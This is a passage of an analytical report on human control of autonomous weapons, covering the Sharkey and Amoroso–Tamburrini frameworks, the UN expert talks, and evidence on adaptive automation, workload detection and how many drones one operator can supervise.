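Sharkey distinguishes levels 2 and 3 more sharply than the evidence supports. In Rovira and colleagues' battlefield experiment, wrong advice greatly reduced people's accuracy whether the computer ranked all the options or showed only the best one. An operator who studies live video for ten minutes before approving a single proposal has surely deliberated more than one who picks from a list in six seconds. If deliberation is the test, Sharkey could accept level 3 on the same condition as level 2. He might answer that a list at least gives the operator options to compare.

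### A strict default with exceptions

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of Sharkey's committee, keep the five levels with small changes but let the required level depend on the weapon and its use. They argue that a single formula for all weapons will be too loose or too strict. The Dutch government, for example, would have accepted control that commanders exercise when they plan a mission, but this leaves the weapon unrestrained afterwards. A uniformly strict rule could outlaw guns that defend ships against missiles, though few people object to these guns.

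Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from three common objections to autonomous weapons:

- **Fail-safe actor.** Machines make mistakes that a person would easily avoid, so a person must be able to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.
- **Accountability attractor.** After an unlawful attack by a machine, a court might find nobody with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires. A person must therefore have enough control to be held responsible.
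- **Moral agency enactor.** Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers, must come from someone capable of moral choice.

By default, every weapon would have to operate at level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions written as if-then rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon does (defend or attack, and against people or objects), where it operates (especially whether civilians are present) and how it works (for example, whether it loiters, learns or joins a swarm). The "then" part sets the level of control the law requires.

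Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 3 for targets that people have identified and mapped before the mission, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also consider it for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as a desert or the high seas, though the operator must still check whether anyone has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. They thought level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive weapons, but later narrowed this exception to weapons that defend only against objects.

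Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they are reasons to choose level 1 or 2. Level 5 is unacceptable unless the limits on area and time are so tight that every choice of target can be traced to a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also word level 4 differently from Sharkey. They require that a supervisor be able to override the machine's choices and abort the attack, which would include stopping a gun mid-burst.

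### The three weapons under these rules

| Weapon and use | Level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predator, crew finds the target | 1 | Permitted by default |
| Predator, software lists possible targets | 2 | Permitted by default |
| Armed drone that attacks a truck after a 20-second veto window | 4 | Not permitted |
| Phalanx in manual mode, against a missile | 3 | Permitted if states agree the defensive exception |
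| Phalanx in automatic mode, against a missile | 4 | Permitted if states agree the defensive exception |
| Harpy searching for radars | 5 | Not permitted |
| Newer Harpy-type weapon that an operator can call off | 4 | Not permitted |

The Phalanx would need the exception even in manual mode, because the computer picks the target and the operator only approves it. The original exception would cover firing at a crewed aircraft, but the narrower version might not.

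Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to a salvo of missiles fired at a specific line of enemy tanks, even though the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. A crew that launched a Harpy at one known radar could claim the same level, but the enemy could move a mobile radar next to a hospital while the Harpy circled.

They are stricter with Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box that an operator has drawn on the map. They would not make an exception for this mode, even though the missile cannot loiter and the operator must therefore already believe that the box contains valid targets. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person select the target, because the autonomous mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

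The Phalanx in automatic mode is the hardest case for the framework. An operator with a second or two to react can barely act as a fail-safe. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that people may be unable to follow some defensive systems, and suggest special rules for them, such as a display that uses colour to show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. The operator could notice an odd object, though perhaps not in time. The automatic mode is tolerable mainly because the gun fires at missiles over open water, a limit people set before the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not usually accept such advance limits as a substitute for control.

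### Can an inspector observe deliberation?

An inspector can often establish a weapon's level by testing whether it fires when nobody presses a button. It is much harder to establish whether the operator deliberated, because considered and reflexive approvals look the same in the log. An inspector could check some of Sharkey's conditions by measuring the time available and testing the means of aborting an attack, but could not directly observe another, whether the operator took an active mental part. A minimum review time would help only partly, since an operator can wait it out without looking at the target information. Simulator exercises with false targets could provide better, though indirect, evidence of deliberation.

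Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) proposes strengthening governments' reviews of their own weapons as one way to implement a future rule on human control. Reviewers can examine the screens and test trained crews, but they cannot know how many targets a commander will later expect each crew to judge in an hour.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose addressing the inspection problem by keeping records of each engagement. Borrowing an idea from Gubrud and Altmann, they suggest that states might have to give these records to a treaty organisation on request if it has enough evidence of illegal autonomous operation. The records could show who approved an attack and how long the evidence for it was on the screen. But the organisation would need evidence of a violation before it could see the records, and the records might themselves be the best evidence available.

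Amoroso and Tamburrini also want the operator to understand the data the machine uses and why it proposes a target. An inspector could test this by asking operators to explain a sample of proposals. In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought most deep neural networks could not provide the reasons for their proposals. If so, a weapon that relied on one would fail their standard even at level 2, so this requirement could exclude more weapons than the levels do.

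### One operator and many targets

A heavier load of targets can leave an operator too little time to deliberate, but it does not change the weapon's level. A weapon whose operator chooses targets from a list is at level 2 whether the operator has two minutes or six seconds for each choice.

Sharkey's condition for level 2 excludes rushed choices in principle, so a regulator cannot judge from the level alone whether the control is adequate. A rule would also have to limit the number of targets per operator.

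The conditions in Amoroso and Tamburrini's if-then rules do not include the operator's workload. They address the quality of control separately, through duties to train operators and design understandable systems. They also argue that their rules would tie the pace of most attacks to human speed. The rules would do so only if commanders respond to a queue by attacking more slowly or adding operators.

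### Who decides the exceptions?

Under the proposal, states would agree on the exceptions together, and anything they had not agreed on would stay at level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest in *Filling the Empty Box* that a state could be required to tell the others which weapons it wants to treat differently and which exception it relies on. The state that owns a weapon would therefore be the first to judge whether it was "defensive", and would have an obvious interest in deciding that it was.

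A strict default is useful when states cannot agree, because a weapon would remain under tight control if one state blocked an exception under a consensus rule. But states would first have to adopt the default, and one state could block that too under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubted that the convention would soon produce such a treaty, and raised the possibility of negotiating elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel landmines. A separate treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and states whose navies have automatic guns would be unlikely to join unless it already contained the defensive exception.

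Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with the United States that the right level of human control depends on the circumstances, but they want other states to have a say in when it may be lower. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) treats even an attack on an authorised target as potentially "unintended" if the facts have changed since the authorisation, for example because of a ceasefire. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a final confirmation at level 3 for much the same reason.

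### Levels and lists in the UN talks

Scales with numbered or named levels have occasionally come up in the UN talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a civil society account of the 2017 meeting, describes a four-level scale from the French brigadier Patrick Bezombes: teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous and autonomous. He said many countries were already developing and deploying systems at the first three levels, and recommended that the experts consider only future technologies such as fully autonomous weapons. Under Sharkey's scale, the experts would instead examine the approvals and vetoes in weapons that armed forces already use.

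The UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, has since preferred a list of measures. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and has no numbered levels. Under the draft, states should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations, and should limit a weapon's autonomous engagements by target type, duration, area and number. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

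Some of these measures resemble Amoroso and Tamburrini's "what" and "where" conditions, but the draft sets no minimum time for deliberation. It also lets states choose between timely deactivation and a mechanism such as self-destruction. A loitering munition that destroyed itself at the end of its search could satisfy that measure even if its crew could not call it off.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) objected that the draft did not clearly ban weapons that inherently lack human control. It also criticised the experts for deleting a requirement that a weapon's effects be traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. By September, the draft again contained provisions on traceability and explainability, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts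 on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. During the talks, the wording had changed to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to modify both nouns, while Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that people exercise the control. According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said it understood that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. On that reading, a government could accept the text and still operate weapons at any of Sharkey's five levels, as long as it considered them already lawful.

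## How adaptive automation decides when to help

A level on Sharkey's scale describes a weapon whose crew and computer divide the work the same way until a person changes the mode. With fixed automation, engineers decide in advance what the machine does, whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed. In adaptive automation, the system itself changes the division of work during use.

Fixed automation can add work when the operator is already busy. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* gives the example of a late change of runway, which forces a pilot to reprogram the flight computer in the last minutes of a descent. In a 1992 report for the US Navy, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues write that automation designed for an average pilot wastes the skills of a better one. An adaptive system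 aims for a moderate workload rather than the lowest possible one. It should take over tasks when the workload peaks and return them afterwards, so that the operator stays practised and aware of the situation.

### From Rouse to drone swarms

In 1976 the engineer William Rouse proposed that a computer and its supervisor should pass decisions back and forth as circumstances changed. A year later he described a scheme that assigned tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. By his own account, the first pilots to hear of the idea responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots positive but still conservative.

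In 1985, Hancock and colleagues proposed sending an operator's physiological signals to a computer that would reassign tasks. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had funded work on a similar link between pilot and aircraft in the 1970s. In 1988, Hancock and Chignell theorized that workload depends on how far the operator is from a goal, how much time is left and how much effort the goal requires.

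Lockheed's Pilot's Associate programme applied adaptive aids to combat aircraft. A later Army version for helicopters had passed simulator and flight tests by 1999. The US Navy ran its own programme for intelligent cockpits, and *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (ed. Morrison, 1993) gives interim guidelines for it. *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) describes an Army-funded design for people who supervise swarms of 30 or more drones.

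### Five triggers

Engineers call the event that switches on a form of automation its invocation. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues described four methods a system can use to decide when this should happen, and suggested combining them. Later papers count the combinations as a fifth method.

The simplest trigger is a critical event that planners specify before the mission. When an aircraft begins a "pop-up" attack, in which it climbs suddenly to release a weapon, the system might activate all its defences. On ships with the Aegis combat system, the commander sets a small number of rules, known as doctrine. In one mode, the system prepares a missile when an enemy aircraft reaches a specified range, but the operator still presses the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system starts the ship's defences by itself. Planners keep the rules few and simple so that they can foresee the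 consequences. Because this trigger takes no account of the operator, it activates automation even when an experienced pilot is coping well, and does not help a pilot who is overwhelmed by an event the planners did not specify.

A system can instead monitor the operator's performance to decide when to help. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission that used this method. Participants identified targets found by a drone, dealt with obstacles in front of a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map where icons sometimes moved. If a participant noticed fewer than half of these moves, the system switched on software that identified the drone's targets.

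Performance measures, however, can take from tens of seconds to many minutes, so help may arrive after the peak in workload has passed. They can also lead to the wrong remedy. Rusnock (2013), in *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking*, notes that performance falls when people have too little to do as well as when they have too much, and more automation would leave a bored operator with even less to do.

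Physiological sensors can continuously track brain activity, heart rate, pupil size or sweating. This makes them useful for monitoring supervisors, who may think hard for minutes without pressing a button. Wilson and Russell used such signals in 2007 to trigger help for people doing a drone task. But heat, physical effort and excitement also change these signals, so the system can mistake them for overload. Even when it detects overload correctly, it may not identify which task is causing it. A pilot with too much to look at may still handle spoken messages easily, and would gain little if the computer took over the radio.

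Operator models, which the Pilot's Associate used, predict overload instead of measuring it, so the computer can help before the workload peaks. One type treats warnings and other events as a queue that the pilot has to work through. If they arrive faster than the pilot can deal with them, the queue grows and the computer can take over some of the work. Another type compares the pilot's actions with scripts for typical manoeuvres to infer what the pilot intends. A model fails when the pilot or the situation differs from its assumptions, and in combat the enemy has good reason to do something unexpected.

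Hybrid systems combine triggers. For example, a warship's computer could take over the tracking of friendly aircraft only if missiles were approaching and the operator showed signs of overload. Kohn and colleagues' swarm interface is close to a hybrid. It subtracts the load of the swarm's tasks from the operator's overall workload to estimate how much comes from elsewhere. When triggers disagree, a system that requires both will miss more cases of overload, but one that acts on either will raise more false alarms.

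### The control loop

Suppose an operator identifies vehicles in video from several drones, and an adaptive system can switch on a target-recognition aid that suggests what each vehicle is. The system runs in a loop throughout the mission.

Adaptive automation begins by measuring, for example, the operator's heart rate, reaction times and number of unfinished tasks. Measuring takes time. If the system uses the last 30 seconds of data, an overload that began 10 seconds ago affects only a third of those data.

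The system then turns the measurements into an estimate of the operator's state, such as a workload score from 0 to 1, and changes the automation if the score exceeds a threshold. Kohn and colleagues would start by highlighting or preselecting the software's suggested target type, which the operator could still change. They would also delay less urgent notices, such as battery alerts, and present them later in groups.

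Each change to the interface is rated by how much it lowers workload and how much it disrupts the operator. Minimising every window except the one for the most urgent task lowers workload a lot but is highly disruptive. Letting the computer choose which sensors to use lowers workload by a similar amount with little disruption. The interface makes more disruptive changes only as workload rises.

The system can display a message when the level of automation changes, alter the screen or switch silently. A silent switch is risky in target recognition because the operator may think the computer has taken over a check that is still the operator's job. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming* recommends that early systems either ask permission to switch on automation or announce the switch and let the operator override it. These options are management by consent and management by exception,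 applied to the change in automation instead of the attack. Because asking permission adds to an overloaded operator's work, the paper would let some responses that protect the crew start without it.

Finally, the system turns off the aid and returns the task to the operator. If it does this too early, the operator is soon overloaded again, but if it waits too long, the operator may become bored and lose track of the situation. The system has to announce this change too, or a vehicle may appear that nobody is identifying.

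### Why one threshold is not enough

A successful aid lowers the workload score that switched it on. If the same threshold turns the aid on and off, the system can switch back and forth even while the mission stays equally busy.

In an invented example, the score without the aid rises from 0.60 to 0.75 during a busy period and then falls to 0.55. The aid lowers the score by 0.15 whenever it is on. One system switches the aid on when the score is above 0.70 and off when it is below. The other also switches it on above 0.70, but leaves it on until the score falls below 0.50.

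| Reading | Score without help | One threshold: score | Aid after reading | Two thresholds: score | Aid after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Off | 0.60 | Off |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | On | 0.75 | On |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Off | 0.60 | On |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | On | 0.60 | On |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Off | 0.60 | On |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Off | 0.40 | Off |

The system with one threshold switches four times during the busy period, while the system with two turns the aid on once and releases it when the work itself eases. The gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the drop in measured workload that the aid causes, with some allowance for noisy measurements. If the two-threshold system released the aid below 0.65, it would switch as often as the one with a single threshold.

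In a 2002 experiment by Clamann, Wright and Kaber, which Rusnock describes, the automation turned on when performance fell one standard deviation below a preset average and turned off when performance rose one standard deviation above that average.

A designer can require the aid to stay on for a minimum time, such as a minute, so that one unusually low reading does not turn it off. The designer can also require the score to stay high for several readings before the aid comes on, but this delays help when the overload is real.

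Rapid switching can disrupt operators as well as annoy them. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people need time to resume a task they have handed over, and that quick changes may leave them unable to settle into either role. Rusnock compared ways of releasing automation in a computer simulation. Fixed durations reduced workload more, while release thresholds better preserved situation awareness. Because the operators were computer models, the comparison could not show how real people respond to repeated handovers.

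### When half the alarms are false

Even a detector that seems accurate can raise many false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose the operator is overloaded 10 per cent of the time. The detector catches 90 per cent of these cases, but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the cases where the operator is coping. In 1,000 checks, the results would be:

| Operator | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
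| Overloaded | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not overloaded | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 alarms are false. The detector raises a false alarm in only a tenth of the cases where the operator is coping, but those cases are nine times as common as cases where the operator is not.

If *p* is the share of time the operator is overloaded, *h* the share of overload the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). About 79 per cent of a detector's alarms would be correct if overload occurred 30 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct if it occurred 2 per cent of the time. A detector tested in an exercise full of emergencies will therefore seem more reliable than it will be on a quiet patrol.

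Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more overload. A hybrid that raises an alarm only when two such detectors agree would do much better if their errors were independent. It would give 81 correct alarms and 9 false ones, and miss 19 cases of overload instead of 10. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a hot cockpit can affect both a pilot's heart rate and sweating.

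When half the overload alarms are false, an aid is worth switching on if it helps an overloaded operator more than it harms one who is coping. Delaying a battery alert for a minute probably meets this condition, as does marking possible vehicles on the video, provided the operator can still see the whole picture and dismiss the marks. Keeping an aid on for a minimum time prolongs the effect of each false alarm, but that matters little for these functions.

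The result is very different if an alarm switches a weapon from requiring the operator's consent to allowing only a veto. In half of these switches, the operator could still judge the target but would lose the protection that the weapon cannot act without approval. In the other half, the operator would be overloaded and so poorly placed to veto in time. A perfect detector would prevent the unnecessary switches, but it would not help overloaded operators veto in time.

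### How well can a machine sense workload?

The detector in the example is about as accurate as good laboratory systems. *EEG-Based Cognitive Load Classification During Landmark-Based VR Navigation* (2025) reports up to 90.8 per cent accuracy in using brain activity to distinguish two levels of load in people navigating a virtual environment. With three levels, accuracy fell to 78.7 per cent. Age, gender, working memory and spatial ability did not predict how well the method worked for a particular person.

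Classifying a pilot's workload from sensor data is harder in a real aircraft. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 35 pilots wear a chest strap and a wristband while flying a small Cessna. The pilots rated their workload after take-off, a steep turn, a stall and landing. For pilots left out of the training data, the best method classified workload correctly 60 per cent of the time. Its macro F1, a score that weights high and low workload equally and is 1 for a perfect result, was also about 0.60.

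When the software's training data included data from the same pilot, the best score rose to 0.79. But overlapping stretches of the same manoeuvre could appear in both the training and test data, which made the test easier. When Xu and colleagues held back a whole manoeuvre, the best score for workload was only 0.39. They had four manoeuvres per pilot, too few to train a personal detector properly.

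The study may understate what a simpler system could do. Its software had to determine whether a pilot found a manoeuvre more demanding than expected for that pilot and manoeuvre. Severe overload might be easier to detect than these modest differences.

Differences between people were also a problem in the laboratory. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026) used recordings of people doing sums of varying difficulty. Two participants had average heart rates of nearly 150 beats per minute, compared with 113 for the group, although everyone was sitting down. A system using a single heart-rate threshold could have classified those two as permanently overloaded.

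Across tasks with three to eight categories, the software's average accuracy was 38 per cent when it had trained on the same person and 27 per cent for people it had not seen. Guessing would score between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the number of categories. When Booth and colleagues then cut the recordings into shorter, overlapping pieces, accuracy rose to 47 per cent for familiar people but fell to 26 per cent for new people. A developer could report the higher figure without having made the detector any more useful to a new crew.

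Workload detectors sometimes transfer better between people in a simulator. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft and EEG* cites an earlier study that reached 82.6 per cent on tests across pilots. The review *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* reports that movement, equipment and poor signals still limit physiological sensing in real aircraft and military field conditions. *Monitoring pilots’ mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression* reports high accuracy in flight from six electrodes, but cautions that its test method does not fully establish how the detector would perform on new data.

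None of these results directly measures how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from a simulator to an aircraft. To find out, a navy or air force would have to train the detector in one setting and test it in the other, preferably on different days. Calibrating the detector for each operator would probably help. In Wilson and Russell's drone task, help triggered by personal thresholds improved performance by 50 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for group thresholds.

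In the earlier example, a detector that is right 60 per cent of the time for both overloaded and coping operators would raise 60 correct alarms and 360 false ones, so six out of seven alarms would be false. Xu and colleagues consider debriefing after a flight the most plausible near-term use for their sensors. An instructor can ask the pilot whether a high reading was real, and nothing in the cockpit has to change during the flight.

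## Evidence from operators supervising several uncrewed vehicles

A workload detector is useful only if the help it triggers improves the operator's work. Much of the evidence on this comes from simulations in which one person supervises several uncrewed vehicles, a job that armed forces want to create. In 2022, *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* noted that a single drone still needed at least one operator and that the Predator needed two.

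### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle effectively. Researchers originally developed a formula for it with ground robots in mind. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its performance back to that level.

Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

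If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, its operator can help three other drones for 30 seconds each before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore 90 / 30 + 1 = 4 drones.

Four drones would keep the operator in this example busy all the time, three would keep the operator busy 75 per cent of the time, and two 50 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell significantly when people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A commander who wanted to stay below that level would therefore assign two drones, half the number the formula gives.

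The formula also assumes that the vehicles are identical and independent. Real drones may all need help at once, for example when they fly into the same jamming.

### Adding the time that drones wait

A drone that needs help does not always get it immediately. The operator may be busy with another drone or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

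Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, the fan-out falls from 4 to 90 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 2.5. In practice, the operator could supervise two drones.

Cummings and Mitchell applied the formula to the MIT experiment on vetoes, which had 12 participants. Problems the operator had not noticed caused an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds for queues. In the heavier session, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help operators had.

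The 36 per cent drop was for operators whose drones fired automatically unless someone vetoed the attack. Even with automatic firing, operators lost a lot of time by overlooking drones that needed a new plan. The operators who got scheduling suggestions did not control their four drones effectively. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were so few participants.

The revised formula may underestimate how many drones an operator can control by counting queueing time twice. While one drone waits in a queue, the operator is helping another, and the formula already counts that help as interaction time. Time lost to unnoticed problems is not counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell included it only when the operator was doing nothing else. They present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction for a particular operator.

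Fan-out also gives designers a reason to remove approvals. Suppose half of a drone's requests for attention are for permission to fire. Without those requests, its neglect time might double to 180 seconds, and the fan-out estimate that includes waiting time would rise from 2.5 to 4. The formula would not show whether the drone attacked the right targets unless the designer had included that in the acceptable level of performance.

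### How many vehicles people managed in simulators

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared experiments by the largest number of vehicles one operator controlled effectively. They estimated the level of automation separately for navigation and mission decisions, such as which target to attack. The table leaves out an experiment on audio alerts and one with air traffic controllers, whose aircraft have pilots on board.

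| Simulated vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff and colleagues' experiments | Consent or exception | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones with a shared planning system | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options or consent | 5 |
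| Munitions that search a wide area | Fully automatic | Consent or exception | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles in flight | Fully automatic | Consent | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues observe that operators controlled four or five vehicles with management by consent and some automated navigation. They associate an increase to between eight and 12 vehicles with management by exception in either navigation or mission decisions. A reader could conclude from this that replacing approval with a veto lets one person control twice as many weapons.

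The table does not support that reading, because the Tomahawk operators handled the most vehicles and, by the reviewers' rating, still had to approve mission decisions. The two largest groups of vehicles both had fully automatic navigation. They were also one-way weapons, which leave little time or fuel for anything beyond setting a goal. Automating navigation may therefore have increased the number of vehicles an operator could handle more than automating attack decisions.

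The numbers are also hard to compare for other reasons. The reviewers assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to experiments (some of them their own) that were not designed to answer this question. Most of those experiments relied on expert observers, not a common measure, to judge whether performance was acceptable. In a separate model that did use a common measure, performance was best with two to four armed drones and fell significantly beyond about five. That measure was based on fuel use, missed targets and delays, so an operator who quickly attacked the wrong target might still have scored well.

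Several of the experiments also tested imperfect aids. In the experiment with a shared planning system, operators became used to accepting the computer's usually correct proposals, and attacked more objects that were not targets at higher levels of automation. The designers eventually limited each operator to four drones. Ruff and colleagues found that when an aid became less reliable, people's trust in it fell as the number of drones grew, but rose when they took an active part in planning. In the small-drone experiments, performance fell as workload rose even when the aid was perfectly reliable.

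### An aid that switches on for people who need it

To show that adaptive automation works, an experiment has to compare it with both fixed automation and no help. Parasuraman and colleagues made both comparisons in a 2009 reconnaissance experiment in which one person supervised a drone and a ground robot.

An earlier experiment used the same task without aids to test how often people noticed an icon move on the map. Its sixteen participants noticed only 13 per cent of the moves that happened while a status bar was flashing elsewhere on the screen, and 35 per cent of those that happened while they were working on the drone's targets. Both rates were low enough that an aid could raise them substantially.

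The main experiment had another 16 participants, aged 18 to 28. Each flew 12 five-minute missions: four without an aid, four with a fixed aid and four with an adaptive one. The aid was software that detected and identified the drone's targets. Participants still had to keep track of its results, because they later had to choose a safe route for a platoon.

The fixed aid came on halfway through the mission for everyone. The adaptive aid came on at the same point, but only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the four icon moves so far. A message told the participant that the aid was available, and the aid stayed on until the end of the mission.

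| Measure | No aid | Fixed aid | Adaptive aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as participants rated it from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aids were significantly better than no aid on all three measures. The adaptive aid was significantly better than the fixed one for noticing moves and for workload, but not for answering questions. With the adaptive aid, participants also acknowledged more radio calls and took an average of 1.27 seconds to do so, compared with 1.48 seconds with the fixed aid.

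The paper reports in one place that participants noticed 54 per cent more icon moves with the adaptive aid than with the fixed one, and in another that they noticed 34 per cent more. The detection rates imply about 35 per cent. Each participant saw 16 icon moves in the second halves of the four missions with each kind of aid, so the average person noticed two or three more with the adaptive aid.

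The computer made only one decision per mission and never took the aid away. The experiment therefore did not test repeated switching, which can disrupt operators, or whether operators can resume a task the computer has been doing.

### Why did the adaptive aid do better?

The adaptive aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at exactly the same moment as the fixed aid. In the harder missions, it came on for every participant. In the easier ones, it stayed off for three people on their first attempt and for one on the second. The usual argument for adaptive automation is that it helps only people who are struggling, but this experiment had just four missions in which the aid stayed off.

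Withholding the aid in four missions cannot account for the difference. Even if the participants in those missions had noticed every icon move, and everyone else had done only as well as with the fixed aid, the average would have been (4 × 100 + 60 × 42.9) / 64, or about 46.5 per cent. The actual average was 57.8 per cent.

Parasuraman and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded these participants. They attribute the benefit of adaptive automation to its sensitivity to differences between people and to changes in each person over time. They also show that people who received the adaptive aid caught up with the three who had not needed it. Neither point explains why the same software, switched on at the same time, worked better when a person's poor performance had triggered it.

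Participants may have learned to take the message as a sign that they had been missing things, and tried harder. For that, they would have had to know or guess which missions were adaptive. The result could also be due to chance, since the difference in noticing moves had a p-value just below 0.02 and the experiment had only 16 participants. A follow-up could test the first explanation by giving everyone the aid at the same time and telling only half of them that their performance had triggered it.

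The experiment is good evidence that a recognition aid frees attention for other tasks, because participants noticed nearly twice as many moves with the fixed aid as without one. It is much weaker evidence for adapting the aid to each person.

### Help at the right time

*Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* (Russell, 2005), a US Air Force dissertation, shows the benefit of good timing more clearly. Russell used operators' physiological signals to trigger help during a simulated attack on enemy air defences. The operators examined radar images from armed drones and selected targets, such as missile launchers. They also monitored the drones for faults and sent commands to correct them.

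Six operators did the two tasks separately so that Russell could compare ways of recognising high load from signals such as brain activity. A neural network generally worked best. Versions of it, each meant to detect one kind of mental load, were right 59 to 91 per cent of the time. Operators then did both tasks together, and the system adapted the simulation to help them when the network detected high load.

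This help reduced missed weapon releases, which counted as mission failures, by 67 per cent. Operators who received help at random times did no better than those who received none. The random condition makes this result more persuasive than the 2009 one because it suggests that the timing of the help mattered, not just receiving it.

A weapon released on time can still hit the wrong object, so the 67 per cent figure reflects how well operators kept up more than how well they chose targets. Wilson and Russell's later drone experiment, in which thresholds set for each person worked better than group thresholds, supports the same conclusion about timing.

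### A control station that directs attention

If unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, a computer could help just by showing the operator where to look. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) tested a station that did this. Thirty volunteers at a South Korean university, with an average age of 23, each supervised six simulated drones on reconnaissance and strike missions.

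The drones flew by themselves. When one entered a mission zone, the operator searched a photograph for a target, which appeared as a box of text. On a strike mission, the operator clicked "Fire" if the photograph contained a target and "Abort" if it did not. Each ten-minute session had 170 reconnaissance and strike tasks, or about one every three and a half seconds.

The adaptive station showed the time left for each task and changed colour when a drone was about to leave its zone. It also used eye-tracking data, the time remaining and the operator's usual speed to recommend which drone to deal with first.

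Suppose an operator takes three seconds per task. If one drone has two seconds left and another has four, the operator should choose the one with four, because there isn't enough time for the other. If the drones have four and seven seconds left, the operator should start with the one with four and can finish both on time, after three and six seconds. In the opposite order, the operator would finish only one on time.

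| Measure | Conventional station | Adaptive station |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.20 s | 2.93 s |
| Tasks completed | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 88.4% | 90.4% |
| Fan-out | 3.01 | 3.26 |

All four improvements were statistically significant. Participants' pupils were also slightly smaller with the adaptive station, which Lim and colleagues interpret as a sign of lower workload.

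The station helped operators reach more drones, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. On both stations, operators completed about 7 per cent of tasks unsuccessfully, or roughly 12 errors per session. The success rate rose only because operators missed fewer tasks. Lim and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were shots at nothing.

Practice may explain some of the gain. According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants used the conventional station first, but according to its results section, the order was random. If everyone used the adaptive station last, they had already done 170 tasks by then, and an 8 per cent gain in speed would be unsurprising.

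It is also unclear how much adapting to the operator contributed. Only the recommendation about which drone to choose used the operator's gaze, and participants rated it much less helpful than the change in screen colour. The colours and countdowns depended only on the time left, so a station could show them without monitoring the operator.

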